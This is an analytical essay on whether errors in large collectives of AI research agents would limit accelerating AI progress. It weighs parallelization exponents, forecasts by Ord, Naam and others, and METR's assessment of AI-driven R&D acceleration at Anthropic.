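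Only the difference between error accumulation in AI collectives and in human research matters for the forecast. If human research had λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, errors would have to push the AI collective's λ down to 0.5 before growth stopped accelerating. If AI collectives corrected their mistakes better than human scientists do, the forecast should be faster.

Copies may still accumulate errors differently from human researchers, because they share more blind spots and their shared log spreads both mistakes and corrections faster than journals do. The history also covers a much smaller workforce than the millions of copies in some forecasts, so there could still be a limit that human researchers never came close to.

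### Trammell's three cases

Trammell makes a similar point about historical data, though he considers limits on parallel work in general. In his model, research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, carry it out, coordinate it and combine the results. He thinks this technology has usually improved fast enough that research inputs were the scarcer of the two. That could change if automation suddenly made researchers abundant.

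| How fast parallelization technology improves | Effect of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | The same explosion as in the standard model |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | An explosion that takes longer |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Perhaps faster growth, but no indefinite acceleration |

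Historical evidence could therefore rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but it can't establish that one would happen. If AI algorithms had improved more slowly than research inputs grew, there would be no such explosion in Trammell's model either. If they have improved faster, as Eth and Davidson believe, any of the three outcomes is still possible, depending on how quickly parallelization technology can improve. Trammell says researchers have barely studied that rate.

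He doesn't mention error correction, but it can naturally be interpreted as part of parallelization technology, because a laboratory can't safely combine results it can't trust. On that interpretation, a forecaster would need to know whether checks improve as fast as the number of agents grows.

Even if errors limited the number of useful copies, progress could still speed up in other ways. Trammell notes that each copy could become more intelligent, for example by getting better at choosing what to research. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to found a competitor, and in some growth models this alone would help technological development a great deal.

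### What a thousand agents would add

Forecasters disagree widely about λ. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, it is 1. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume a larger effect in a 2026 paper, as the futurist Ramez Naam points out in an October 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion. In their paper, doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast when the level of software is held fixed, which corresponds to λ = 1.38.

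At the other end, Toby Ord estimates 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*.

| λ | Gain from doubling labour | Speed of 1,000 agents, relative to one | Length of each software doubling, relative to the last (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Ord, low) | 1.4 times | 32 times | 1.00 |
| 0.7 (Ord, high) | 1.6 times | 126 times | 0.87 |
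| 1 (toy model) | 2 times | 1,000 times | 0.71 |
| 1.38 (Chan and colleagues) | 2.6 times | 13,700 times | 0.54 |

The last figure for 1,000 agents may be unfair to Chan and colleagues, since effective labour needn't be a simple count of copies. Even so, errors would have to lower λ far more under their assumption than under Ord's estimate to stop growth from accelerating. With β = 0.5, growth would accelerate until errors had reduced λ from 1.38 to 0.5, the start of Ord's range.

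Numbers like these matter because the supply of agents could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030, according to a cautious estimate in *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report on an essay by Google DeepMind's Tim Genewein. Genewein also lists the spread of errors as one of the problems of large collectives. If λ stayed in Ord's range, a thousandfold increase in agents would make research 32 to 126 times as fast, before allowing for increasing difficulty and the computing that experiments need.

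Ord's low exponents are weak evidence for the error argument. He says that they are "very much in line with estimates from economists" for human teams. If that is right, AI collectives lose about as much from working in parallel as people do, and there is no reason to lower a forecast that already uses human data. His estimate also covers every kind of loss, so much of it may come from duplicated work rather than errors.

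Ord also thinks progress might level off because of growing complexity or fundamental limits, even if AI could replace the full range of human research skills (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). In the feedback equation, growing complexity would mean a high β, which could stop acceleration even if agents never made a mistake.

### Benchmark scores and research speed

Naam thinks returns to additional agents are weaker than any of these exponents imply. He accepts that more agents finish many problems sooner, but argues that they help much less with harder problems. In his view, the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, or to even weaker ones.

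If the pace of research grew with the logarithm of the number of agents, it would hardly matter to a takeoff forecast whether errors were the cause. With β = 0.5, growth on fixed chips would start to slow once the collective had more than about seven agents. For any positive β, growth would slow once the collective was large enough, because a power of A eventually outgrows any logarithm.

However, a logarithmic curve of benchmark scores doesn't imply logarithmic returns in the pace of research. Suppose a benchmark's problems take between one and a million agent-hours, with a sixth of them in each tenfold range. If agents have one hour per problem and lose nothing by working in parallel, ten of them solve a sixth of the problems, 100 solve a third and 1,000 solve half. Each tenfold increase adds about 17 percentage points, so the curve is logarithmic even though λ is exactly 1, since 1,000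 agents do in one hour what a single agent would do in 1,000 hours.

The scores rise slowly in this example because the remaining problems are harder. The feedback equation already accounts for increasing difficulty through β, so using the score curve in place of L^λ would count that difficulty twice. A better way to estimate λ is to compare how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result. In Anthropic's tests, the smaller groups caught up with 100 agents when they had more time, which suggests that the extra agents made the work faster.

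Naam's argument works better for problems that today's agents couldn't solve in any amount of time. He expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs before it can sustain itself, and doubts that even millions or billions of copies of today's models would keep making such breakthroughs. If AI progress depends on them, most of the copies will run out of useful work, even if every result they produce is correct.

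In an earlier post, Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He observed that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments follows a power law in token use, the exponent is about 0.1. But the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free, and a laboratory might use extra tokens to choose better experiments instead of running more. So the exponent doesn't measure how much more progress the agents made possible.

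He also notes that even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. He infers that they are far from able to string together weeks of work. If success on each short task were independent, agents would complete twelve in a row, or up to three hours of work, only 16% of the time. OpenAI's estimates for tasks of two to four hours were higher, at 23% in March and 46% in October. Multiplying the short-task rate is therefore too pessimistic, at least for projects of a few hours, but a project of several weeks would still usually need human help.

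### Better models and better checks

The most important reply to the error argument is that agents' error rates will fall as the rest of the loop improves. Better models make fewer mistakes and can catch more of the ones that remain. Suppose errors initially leave a collective with 40% of its potential output, and better models gradually raise that to 90%. Research then speeds up by a factor of 2.25 on top of the usual feedback. This is a large gain but a one-time one, because output can't rise above 100% of its potential by removing errors.

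Better checks have a more lasting effect if errors would otherwise put a ceiling on output. If each error does harm in proportion to the number of agents, halving the uncorrected errors per result each time the number of agents doubles keeps the total loss at a constant share of output.

OpenAI's estimates give a very rough idea of whether models improve that quickly. If agents fail at a constant rate, a rise in success from 23% to 46% on tasks of similar length means that failures per hour fell by 47% in seven months. At Forethought's six-month doubling time for software, failures per hour would fall by about 42% per doubling. If uncorrected errors fell at the same rate, the ceiling would rise by about 73% with each doubling. That is more than the 41% needed for acceleration when β is 0.5, but less than the 100% increase in the number of agents. The result would resemble the middle case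 in Trammell's model, in which the explosion takes longer.

This calculation has several problems. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, and the newer models also benefited from more training compute, which wouldn't keep growing on fixed hardware. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's figures include failures that people noticed, whereas the ceiling depends on mistakes that nobody catches. Uncaught mistakes may fall more slowly, because a stronger agent's wrong results can be more convincing. There seem to be no published measurements of how the rate of unnoticed errors changes between model generations, so we can't tell which of Trammell's cases applies.

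### Speed can become capability

Even if extra agents only made research faster, they could still help bring about an intelligence explosion. Understanding AI points out that agents running experiments on improving AI don't get smarter themselves, but the next model does. If a laboratory gets a year's worth of improvements in four months, it can use a better model for the remaining eight.

The agents still have to wait for experiments to finish. OpenAI's Noam Brown doesn't expect parallel agents to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, according to Understanding AI, but he hasn't ruled out a threefold improvement. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, making research three times as fast would take about five to nine times as much labour, and making it a hundred times as fast would take 720 to 10,000 times as much. Brown's view therefore fits Ord's estimate well, even if errors don't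 get worse as collectives grow.

A threefold speedup would still be a major change. At Forethought's estimate of six months per doubling, ten doublings take five years. If the speedup lasted, they would take 20 months. A limit on the number of useful agents could therefore prevent runaway acceleration but still leave governments and companies with much less time to prepare.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

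The best recent measurement of how much AI speeds up a real laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main conclusions at length.

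The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

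METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research compute stayed fixed, doubling the pace of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If compute grew in step with labour, doubling both would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%.

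On either estimate, the work of finding and fixing AI's mistakes hasn't cancelled out its benefits at Anthropic. But this is weak evidence about large AI collectives working alone. METR learned that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people, who can catch some of the errors before anyone builds on them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caution that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Errors should also do the least harm on these tasks.

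In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In Greenblatt's model, 12 times as much labour with no extra computing would make progress 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate of twice as fast. Time lost to errors and checking could explain some of the gap. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and employees may overestimate how much the model helps them.

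METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months, but that list doesn't include checking. METR isn't confident in its conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

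A doubled pace also does not show that λ is greater than β, because that condition applies when better software is the only thing increasing the research effort, and Anthropic also added computing power. A laboratory can speed up for years by adding inputs even if its software loop would slow down on fixed hardware.

METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role at Anthropic, which should make the effect of errors easier to see. If uncorrected mistakes do more damage as more agents work without supervision, progress should be slower than expected from the growth in agents and computing. The shortfall should be largest in research that has no reliable score. Benchmarks of easily verified tasks might not show it for some time.
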